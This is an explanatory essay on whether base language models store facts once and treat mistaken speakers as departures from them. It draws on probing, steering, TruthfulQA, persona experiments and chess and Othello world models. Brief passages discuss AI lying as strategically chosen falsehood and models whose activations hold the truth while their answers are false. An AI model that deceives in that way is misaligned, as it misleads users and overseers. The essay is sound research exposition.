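# Whether pre-trained language models represent expert accounts and speakers' false claims differently

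## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, whose authors include people who know their subject and people who are wrong about it. Training on text alone produces a *base model*. The chat assistants that most people use are base models with further training, often on human ratings of their answers. A base model has to predict what both informed and mistaken authors write, and it could do so in two broad ways. It could store one account of the facts and represent mistaken claims as departures from it, or it could store true and false accounts on equal terms and use the context to select between them.

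Someone who writes in defence of a flat Earth will sooner or later have to explain why a ship sailing away from a beach disappears hull first and mast last, as one would expect on a curved surface. Flat-Earth writers do not usually deny this, but attribute it to perspective, haze or waves, and some add that a good telescope brings the hull back. To predict such a passage well, a model needs information about both the world and the writer. Hulls do vanish first, and a sceptical reader will raise curvature as the explanation, but the writer rejects curvature and draws on a known stock of alternatives. A model with only the facts would wrongly predict "because the Earth curves", while one with only a stock of flat-Earth phrases would do badly as soon as the writer turned to an observation that the stock did not cover.

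Information about the world helps to predict where a false theory's believers will need an excuse, even when it does not settle which excuse a writer will choose. Sunsets on a flat Earth are an example. *A Theory Gone Flat*, an essay that works through the geometry, puts the Sun on a circular track above a flat disk. This track places the noon Sun overhead in the right locations and accounts for the seasons, but the Sun never comes near the horizon. Seen from the north pole at an equinox, it would circle all day at 32.5° above the horizon. Dropping the Sun below the disk would darken the whole upper side at once, which nobody observes. Believers therefore need a separate story to explain the sunsets people see.

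The forum essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are a family of language models) distinguishes making an error from predicting which error someone else will make. An actress who plays a person's errors correctly need not be error-prone herself. Similarly, a good predictor could represent the facts while producing the error. The example does not show that training yields such a predictor, since a model might also learn the mistaken person's habits of inference and apply them without using the facts.

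### Prediction, activations and probes

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

$$L(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

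where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat{p}$ is the model's estimate of it. In words: take the probability that the model gave to the text that actually occurred, take the negative logarithm, and average over the training data.

Suppose that 100 documents contain the words "The Earth is", and that 90 continue with "round" and 10 with "flat". A model that assigns 0.9 to "round" and 0.1 to "flat" has an average loss, in natural logarithms, of 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.325. A model that assigns 0.99 to "round" and 0.01 to "flat" has a higher loss, about 0.47, even though it gives the true answer more probability, because the loss measures only how well a model predicts the text. Suppose also that the earlier sentences of each document reveal what kind of author wrote it. A model that used those sentences could assign a probability near 1 to the right word every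 time, and its loss would fall almost to zero. Training therefore favours models that infer what kind of author is writing. The persona hypothesis, the idea that models sort speakers into types, starts from this point.

The model processes its input through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token position. The last layer turns them into probabilities. Information the model has extracted from the text so far, whether about ships or about the writer, can affect the prediction only if the activations contain it in some form.

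A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on many statements labelled true or false, records the activations $a$, and finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$ is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The weights define a *truth direction*, along which true and false statements separate. A simple method is to set $w$ to the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones.

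A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. *Steering* tests whether it does. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. A probe may also have picked up something other than truth. Working mainly with a base model, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that probing methods that don't use truth labels seem to find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent.

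A model's activations can also disagree with its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports tests of two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on negated statements about geography. Probes of the models' activations separated the true statements from the false ones without error, but the models' true-or-false answers were much worse. On a sensitivity score that is zero for answers unrelated to the truth, OLMo 2 scored only 0.80. Apertus scored −0.88, meaning that its answers tended to rank false statements above true ones. Both models answered "False" almost every time. Fine-tuning on example responses corrected the answers, and the probes remained error-free throughout. A base model's wrong answer is thus weak evidence that its activations lack the right one, at least for statements as simple as these.

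### Symmetric and asymmetric representation

In an *asymmetric representation*, the model stores the facts once and uses them for every speaker. It represents a mistaken speaker with the same facts, plus the exception that this person denies, for example, that the Earth curves. In a *symmetric representation*, the model stores the globe account and the flat-Earth account in the same way, and the context selects one of them. Both could produce the same text, but a researcher should find differences inside the model and over the course of training.

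| What the researcher measures | Asymmetric representation | Symmetric representation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the facts while the model writes for a mistaken speaker? | Yes | Only as well as it can read the false account while the model writes for an expert |
| Can a probe read the speaker's false belief when the speaker is absent? | No, or only faintly | As well as it can read the facts in the mistaken speaker's text |
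| Which does the model learn first? | The facts | Whichever is more frequent or easier to learn; neither, if they are equal in both respects |

The first row alone cannot settle the matter. A model with two accounts on equal terms might keep both active all the time, and a probe would then find the facts in the flat-Earther's text just as it would in an asymmetric model. Separating the hypotheses requires a comparison with the reverse case. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained probes on Alice's contexts and applied them to Bob's, and vice versa, to see whether "pretraining has induced asymmetries in how knowledge is represented". The same design can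 be used on base models, but the results may not carry over, because the fine-tuned models learned Bob's errors in a short burst after pre-training, whereas a base model is trained on text from both flat-Earthers and astronomers from the start.

Yes-or-no questions are a problem for the measurement in the second row. If a speaker is wrong about every such question, the speaker's belief is always the opposite of the truth, so any probe that detects one also detects the other. A useful test needs false beliefs that are more than the negation of a fact, such as "The hull vanishes because of perspective." Mallen and colleagues also addressed this. In their addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the correct result with its first digit raised by one. Errors like Bob's, which follow one consistent false rule, are *coherent errors*. *Random errors* follow no rule, so one wrong answer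 doesn't help predict the next. A model could store a coherent error as an account in its own right, so coherent errors are a harder test of the asymmetric hypothesis than random errors.

Under the asymmetric hypothesis, a model learns the facts first, because it stores errors as departures from them. But texts that take a round Earth for granted vastly outnumber flat-Earth texts, and a symmetric model would also learn the more common account first. The order of learning therefore helps distinguish the two hypotheses only where true and false accounts are about equally frequent in the training data. Even then, the model could learn the facts first because they are easier to compress. This is the argument from simplicity, and it does not by itself require that the model store errors as departures.

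The two hypotheses are ends of a range. A model could treat the shape of the Earth asymmetrically and the doctrines of rival religions symmetrically, and the training objective does not require it to use the same scheme for every topic.

### Copied falsehoods, fabricated errors and lies

Language models output false statements for several reasons, and only some of these falsehoods come from a mistaken speaker. A *copied falsehood* is one that people assert in the training text and that the model reproduces. The benchmark *TruthfulQA* tests for these with 817 questions, in 38 categories, that invite popular misconceptions. When *TruthfulQA* appeared in 2021, the best model was the largest GPT-3, a base model, prompted to be helpful. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for humans, and 42% of its answers were both false and informative, against 6% for humans. Larger models did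 worse than smaller ones. Those scores are old, but it still makes sense that larger base models would do worse, because a model that predicts human text better also predicts human misconceptions better.

A *fabricated error* has no such source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They used the chat application, so the model had already been post-trained. Their mathematical analysis shows that base models will make errors even when the training data contains no false statements, because some facts are arbitrary and appear too rarely to be learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the data as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", but don't analyze them formally. An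 answer that changes with every attempt suggests fabrication, but a single wrong answer could be fabricated or copied, and it can be hard to tell which without searching the training corpus.

A *lie*, in the ordinary sense, is an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) offers a definition that does not require ascribing beliefs to machines. It counts an AI system's statement as a lie if the statement is false and was strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. GPT-3 by default was not a liar in this sense, because its statements were not optimised for any particular effect on the reader. The paper also distinguishes honesty, which is agreement between statement and belief, from truthfulness, which is agreement between statement and world, so the flat-Earther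 is honest but untruthful.

Copied falsehoods bear on how a model represents experts and mistaken speakers, because only they come from training text containing someone whose false belief the model has to predict. A made-up birthday is not part of anyone's account of the world. When a model writes for a character who lies, the facts may well be readable from its activations, but the character knows those facts too, so a model of the character's mind would have to include them. Finding the facts in the activations means more when the model writes for a *mistaken speaker*, who asserts the falsehood sincerely, because the facts are then not part of what the speaker believes.

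### True, said by experts, said most often

"The Earth is round" is true, and it agrees with experts and with most texts. If a probe is trained only on statements like this, we cannot tell which of these properties it detects.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. They study only falsehoods that the training data support, not fabrications. They contrast their hypothesis with what they call the classic view, on which a model asked whether a vaccine is safe tends to give the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true. Frequency is ambiguous here, because many texts mention that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a good number of their writers do not believe it. Evans and colleagues nevertheless give this superstition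 as an example of the falsehoods that GPT-3 would output.

An *expert account*, meaning what informed sources say on a subject, can also be false. *Can a language model discover heliocentrism* describes a small base model of 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on translations of ancient and medieval texts after notes that might refer to modern astronomy were filtered out. The learned authorities in such a corpus put the Earth at the centre. If the model stored one account and treated other speakers as departures from it, that account would presumably be the authorities'. Such an asymmetric representation therefore doesn't guarantee truth, because what it stores as fact is what the testimony and observations in the corpus best support.

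A model may also track how plausible a claim sounds instead of whether it is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two. The prompt contains example claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that tracks plausibility will do badly. Over pre-training, performance switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of improving steadily. This complicates any claim that base models learn the facts first, since a signal that tracks truth at one checkpoint may track plausibility at the next.

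*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that training on text alone does not make truth the standard by which a model's internal states count as correct, even if the training text is largely true. This argument is compatible with finding a direction in a base model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but it is a reason not to call that direction the model's belief.

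## How a model infers who is speaking

Few documents in a training corpus are labeled with their author's reliability, so a base model has to infer it from the text. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that next-word prediction encourages this inference, because writers in a corpus contradict each other while each document mostly reflects one person's beliefs. If a passage begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", predicting the rest depends on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would believe, even though such people are rare.

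### Prediction as a mixture over speakers

Let $x$ be the text so far, $y$ the next words and $s$ a possible speaker. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid s, x)$$

The probability that the text continues with $y$ is a sum over possible speakers. Each term is the probability of that speaker given the text so far, $x$, multiplied by the probability that the speaker would continue with $y$. By Bayes' rule, the first factor is proportional to how common the speaker is times how likely that speaker was to write $x$.

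Suppose that 90% of speakers are careful and 10% are conspiratorial. A careful speaker writes "the moon landing was a hoax" with probability 0.001, and a conspiratorial one with probability 0.3. A careful speaker's next claim is false with probability 0.01, and a conspiratorial speaker's with probability 0.5. Before any text appears, the chance that a claim is false is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%. After the sentence about the moon landing,

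$$p(\text{conspiratorial} \mid \text{hoax}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 0.97$$

and the chance that the next claim is false is 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 49%. The next claim could be about vaccines or the price of gold, and the estimate would rise just the same.

The odds that the speaker is conspiratorial fall more slowly than they rise. The hoax sentence multiplies them by 300, from 1:9 to about 33:1, whereas a true claim only about halves them. If claims are independent given the speaker, five true claims in a row bring the odds back to roughly even, and nine bring them below 1:9.

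This formula doesn't favour either the symmetric or the asymmetric hypothesis, because it doesn't specify how the model predicts what each speaker would say. Knowing that half of a speaker's claims are false also isn't enough to identify which ones are false.

### Do models make this inference?

Andreas tested the idea on a made-up encyclopedia. Authors of type A believe one set of propositions, authors of type B believe a different set, and authors of type O believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network from scratch on 10,000 articles, only to predict the next token, as base models are trained. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and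 each token is one proposition, this is about the best possible score, because one type-O author in sixteen will by chance draw all five propositions from the same set. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for type-A articles, it produced type-A propositions 89% of the time.

Nothing in this encyclopedia makes type A right and type B wrong, so a network can learn to recognise authors without representing truth. Andreas concludes that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, only beliefs for the individual authors it models. That seems right for the encyclopedia but is less clear for real corpora, whose authors mostly describe the same world and have to account for the same observations, such as ships disappearing hull first over the horizon.

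An experiment on real text gives similar evidence for a simpler trait, whether a reviewer liked a product. Andreas recounts that in 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

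The most direct evidence about truthfulness from a base model comes from changing the prompt. GPT-3 scored 58% on *TruthfulQA* when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". Andreas reports that it scored about 38% with a generic prompt, and below 20% with a prompt that contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. None of the prompts included facts relevant to the test questions, so they must have worked by changing what kind of answerer the model was predicting. But we can't tell from these scores whether the professor's answers and the conspiracy theorist's answers draw on the same stored facts.

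Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models weigh evidence about speakers as Bayes' rule prescribes, mainly using an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured the probability that its next answer would match. Under Bayes' rule, each example adds to the logarithm of the odds, so the probability should follow an S-shaped curve that changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The measured probabilities followed such a curve, and a fitted Bayesian model predicted held-out values with a correlation of 0.98. However, the fitted model had to give later examples less weight than earlier ones, which an ideal observer would not do if the examples were independent.

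The moon-landing example also implies that errors should cluster, because each error is evidence about the speaker. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that in most of its tasks, instruction-tuned and reasoning models were less likely to get an item right the more earlier items they had gotten wrong. Code was a partial exception. This is weak evidence for speaker inference, because errors could also cluster when a problem is hard or when later steps depend on a wrong result.

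Base models may underuse evidence about authorship, at least in their explicit answers. In *Represented but misread*, six base models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer's log-odds would shift by ln 16, or about 2.77, between these two prompts. The base models shifted by less than this, and most of their post-trained versions by more. Probes on the models' activations separated human from AI texts well, but so did simple classifiers based on words and word pairs. The activations therefore contained information about the author, but much of it was available from surface wording, and it concerned whether the author was human rather than reliable.

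### The persona hypothesis

Recognising a speaker helps with topics on which the model has read that speaker. A model has to connect speakers across subjects to predict whether someone who is right about vaccines will also be right about economics. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues therefore adds a level to the mixture, the *persona*, which is a cluster of speakers with shared traits. In their example, the BBC and the *New York Times* share a cluster because they have a similar formal style and many of the same beliefs, while InfoWars belongs to another. Joshi and colleagues propose that a model infers from the context whether the speaker belongs to a truthful cluster, represents this in its activations, and generates text to match. They add that this is possible only if truthful speakers in the training data share recognisable features. The closely related truth co-occurrence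 hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

The experiments on real language used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca questions from *TruthfulQA*, recorded its activations before it began to answer, and trained linear probes to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%, better than random guessing. Probes on the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than chance, and performance improved as the model processed more of the question. Probing the completed answer improved performance only slightly.

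Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detects style or false presuppositions in the question. For example, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" presupposes a falsehood, while "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" does not. The probe might also detect how difficult the question is for Alpaca. They argue that topic alone cannot explain the result, because the probe beat random guessing in five of the six largest categories. But difficulty and phrasing also vary within a category, so either could still explain the result.

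Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers, as scored by an automated judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. When humans judged the answers, the share was 32% before fine-tuning, 58% after truthful fine-tuning and 7% after untruthful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-answering datasets did not increase truthfulness, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gain. Since the training facts had little to do with the test facts, they infer that fine-tuning moved the model towards a persona that it already represented.

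Part of the gain could come simply from the model learning to contradict the question, since many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false presupposition and "no" is often the right answer. Joshi and colleagues checked for this with 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions. On these, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than ten points on each figure, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The harm from training on falsehoods clearly carried over to the new questions, but the benefit from training on truths may not have.

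### The arithmetic experiment

Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer base models from scratch on equations, with no ordinary language, to test whether the training data must contain a truthful cluster. Each equation begins with a token that names an agent. Each operator has two interpretations, and the experimenters randomly chose which one counts as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 on the true interpretation (addition) and 1 on the false one (subtraction). An agent that is truthful about an operator uses the true interpretation at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent uses it at most 20%.

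One experiment used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one condition, two agents formed a truthful cluster: they were truthful about every operator, and the other two were untruthful about every operator. In the other condition, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so the data contained all the true answers but no group of agents was generally right. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, then tested them on the other half. For every number of operators, the probes did better with the truthful cluster. Their results also varied less with it.

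A further experiment tested whether the models themselves would generalise. Agents A, B and C appeared in training with all four operators, and agents D to G with only the first three. The models then had to predict how D to G would use operator 4.

| Agent | Truthful about, with a truthful cluster | Truthful about, without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | All four operators | 1 and 2 |
| B | All four operators | 3 and 4 |
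| C | None | 2 and 4 |
| D | None of 1–3 | None of 1–3 |
| E | 3 | 3 |
| F | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| G | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

With the cluster, the models gave the true answer more probability the more truthful the agent had been, so they tended to answer correctly for G on operator 4 and incorrectly for D. Without the cluster, they showed no consistent trend and tended to answer falsely for G. The training agent most similar to G was A, which gave the same true answers as G on operators 1 and 2 but was wrong about operator 4.

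The experiment shows that models can extend a speaker's behaviour to new subjects when the data contain groups of similar speakers, but not that they learn what is true. In the four-agent version, the two clusters are mirror images, so relabelling the false interpretations as true would not change the data. A group of conspiracy theorists who agreed with one another would form a persona just as easily. The agent tokens also identify the speaker, so the model doesn't have to infer who is speaking from style and content. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the design makes true and false answers equally easy to compute, so it can't show whether the truth is simpler to model in real text.

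A preprint version of the paper reports another test of how the model stores the two accounts. Using the model trained with a truthful cluster, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer and another to read the false answer, just before the model produced its own. For the untruthful agent D, the probes recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. For the truthful agent G, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation never exceeded 48%. The model apparently computed both answers and selected one to suit the agent, which is closer to a symmetric than an asymmetric representation. The true answer was easier to read in D's equations than the false answer was in G's, but frequency could explain this, because two of the three agents that supplied examples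 of operator 4 were truthful.

### Reliability, style and truth

Recent attempts to find a representation of reliability have mostly used models with training beyond text prediction. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) probed three instruction-tuned models on 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products that readers had rated for trustworthiness. Probes on the best of hundreds of attention heads distinguished high from low ratings with 62% to 67% accuracy, so a typical probe was less accurate. Yeo and colleagues attribute the signal to pre-training, but they didn't test the models before instruction tuning. The readers also could not check whether the accounts were true, so their ratings measure only how trustworthy the accounts seemed.

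A probe for reliability can also succeed just by recognising names. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes probes for the credibility of news outlets in a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. A simple probe separated high- from low-credibility outlets perfectly at every layer. But probes could also learn arbitrary labels for the outlets with a mean accuracy of 64%, so the perfect score does not show that the model represents credibility. In a stricter test, probes predicted credibility scores for outlets they had not seen in training, and explained up to 79% of the variance. This is better evidence that the model represents something general about credibility, but the model is not a base language model.

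To learn which sources are reliable, a base model has to tell them apart. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that pre-training on unlabelled documents leaves a model to do this mainly by superficial style. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) applies the mixture formula to models pre-trained on artificial grammars, where the hidden grammar takes the place of the speaker. Source labels made the grammar easier to infer, but the model then also had to predict the label accurately. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), developers supplied web addresses during pre-training on real documents. Replacing the addresses with random strings worked about as well, so it was enough to indicate which documents belonged together, without a reputable name for the model to recognise.

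Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability itself. They fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text that gave famous people random aliases, still using the next-token objective. Each definition of an alias began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the "reliable" tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the "unreliable" tag contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and in the Pythia family it first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. However,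 when the questions asked directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that when models were fine-tuned on synthetic documents asserting new facts, changing the people and institutions behind the claims made little difference to how well the models learned them. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened learning somewhat. This fits the suggestion that models rely on style, but the rewriting often made the documents more generic as well.

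Even an accurate estimate of who is reliable can lead to false answers. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), prompts for medical questions stated that someone, from a medical student up to a board-certified physician, endorsed a particular answer. The more expert the endorser, the more a correct endorsement raised accuracy and the more an incorrect one lowered it. The same pattern held for law and mathematics questions, and reasoning models, which have further training after pre-training, were about as susceptible as the others. Deferring to the more expert source is sensible when a model doesn't have the answer, but the greater damage from experts' wrong endorsements shows that the models' estimates of the speaker sometimes overrode whatever they represented about the facts.

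## What models learn from the games of imperfect players

Board games make it possible to establish the facts and to measure how reliable a player is and how bad a mistake is, which is often hard to do with ordinary text. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess because the true state of the world, the position of the pieces, is always known. A game record lists only the moves, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", so a model has to work out the position from them. A chess engine can score each move, and players have ratings based on their results.

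A weak player sees the same position as a strong player but misses the best move, so a weak move is not quite the same as a false statement. Finding the position in a model's activations therefore shows that the model represents something about the world, but not that it represents the best move. The best move corresponds to the Earth's curvature in a flat-Earther's essay, and the question is whether the model still represents that move while predicting a blunder.

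Unless noted otherwise, the models in this section learned only to predict the next token in game records, so they correspond to base language models.

### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games made of random legal moves. Each token named a square, and nothing in the data described the rules or the shape of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games,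 the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, against about 25% on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes also work if the labels are "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. A truth probe could likewise fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels.

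To test whether the model used this representation, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the model's training data reached such a board, so the model must have computed its predictions from the altered representation.

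Random games have no good or bad players, so this experiment tests only for a model of the world. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 112,000 games from human championships. It predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. These error rates may reflect the much smaller dataset.

### Inferring position and skill in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether language models trained on human chess games represent the board position and the players' skill. He trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from Lichess to predict the next character of each game record. The records did not include the players' ratings. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and by the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games it played differed from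 every game in the training data.

Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. The best probe on the larger model was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. Another probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the random network. The skill result is less impressive than it looks, because the test excluded the many players rated in between. A probe that estimated exact ratings had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 on a random network.

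Karvonen tested whether the model used its board representation by deleting a piece from it. He found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. If the model used the representation, it should then move as if the piece were gone. The edit raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The unedited model scored low because it often moved the missing piece. The edit also blurred the represented positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

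For skill, he subtracted the average activations in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games and used the difference for steering. The table shows the larger model's win rate against the weakest level of the engine Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

| Start of the game | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
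| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Steering the model towards high skill hardly helped in normal games, but it raised the win rate by a factor of 2.6 in games that opened with random moves. This is probably because the random moves looked like those of bad players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The model therefore seems to have played badly partly because it was predicting the moves of bad players, and it recovered some of its ability when the researcher raised its estimate of their skill.

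### From moves to a prediction, step by step

These results suggest the following account of how the model predicts a move:

1. The model reads the characters of the game so far.
2. Over its early and middle layers, it combines the moves into a representation of the position. The board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller model, and the larger model needed 12 of its 16 layers to reach similar accuracy.
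3. It also estimates the players' skill from the quality of their moves. The skill probes were most accurate at the last layer.
4. In the last layers, the skill estimate influences which of the possible moves gets the most probability.

Karvonen infers the parallel computation of position and skill from where the probes peaked, and presents it as a hypothesis. In the notation of the mixture over speakers, with $k$ for skill level, it amounts to

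$$p(\text{move} \mid \text{game}) = \sum_k p(k \mid \text{game})\; p(\text{move} \mid \text{position}, k)$$

Suppose a player must defend a threatened queen, and strong players find the right move 80% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. If the game so far suggests a 90% chance that the player is strong, the model should give the right move a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If earlier blunders have reduced that chance to 10%, the probability should be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The position is the same in both cases. The representation is asymmetric to the extent that the model can use one board to predict moves at every skill level, without needing separate boards for strong and weak players.

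It is less clear whether the model also computes the right move when it predicts a weak player. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Maia-2, a model trained to predict human moves at a given skill level. Maia-2 receives the board and the players' ratings as input, so it does not have to infer either. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. So when Maia-2 predicted that a weak player would overlook a threat, probes could usually still detect the threat in its activations.

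The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into moves, to choose the best move. In held-out positions, this raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating and applied it to lower ones, so the low-rating activations must contain much of the same information in a similar form. However, they trained a separate output layer for each concept, and each did considerably worse on positions involving other concepts, so some of the recovered skill may have come from the new layers. The asymmetric hypothesis also predicts that a weak player's blunder is harder to read from the activations when the model plays as an expert than the best move is when it plays as a novice. Stable concept probes can't establish this.

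### Why averaging removes some mistakes and keeps others

A model can also outplay everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models of 50 million parameters on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, with a different limit for each model. The models saw the moves and the results but no ratings. In games against Stockfish, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 when they took the most probable move almost every time. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass the best players in its training data.

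The researchers controlled the choice of moves with a setting called *temperature*. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Temperature changes only how the model chooses a move from its probabilities, but not how it represents a given position.

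Suppose the training data comes from five equally common players who all face the same position. Each plays the right move 40% of the time and a mistake the other 60%. If each player makes a different mistake, the model will learn probabilities of 0.40 for the right move and 0.12 for each of the five mistakes. If all five make the same mistake, it will learn 0.40 for the right move and 0.60 for that mistake.

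| Temperature | Right move, if mistakes differ | Right move, if players share the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| Near 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

For instance, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. If the mistakes differ, the right move's probability becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 5 × 0.0144), or 69%. If the players share a mistake, it becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Low temperature works like a vote in which the most common move wins. It makes mistakes rarer when they differ between players, even if every player is usually wrong, and makes a shared mistake more frequent than it was in the data.

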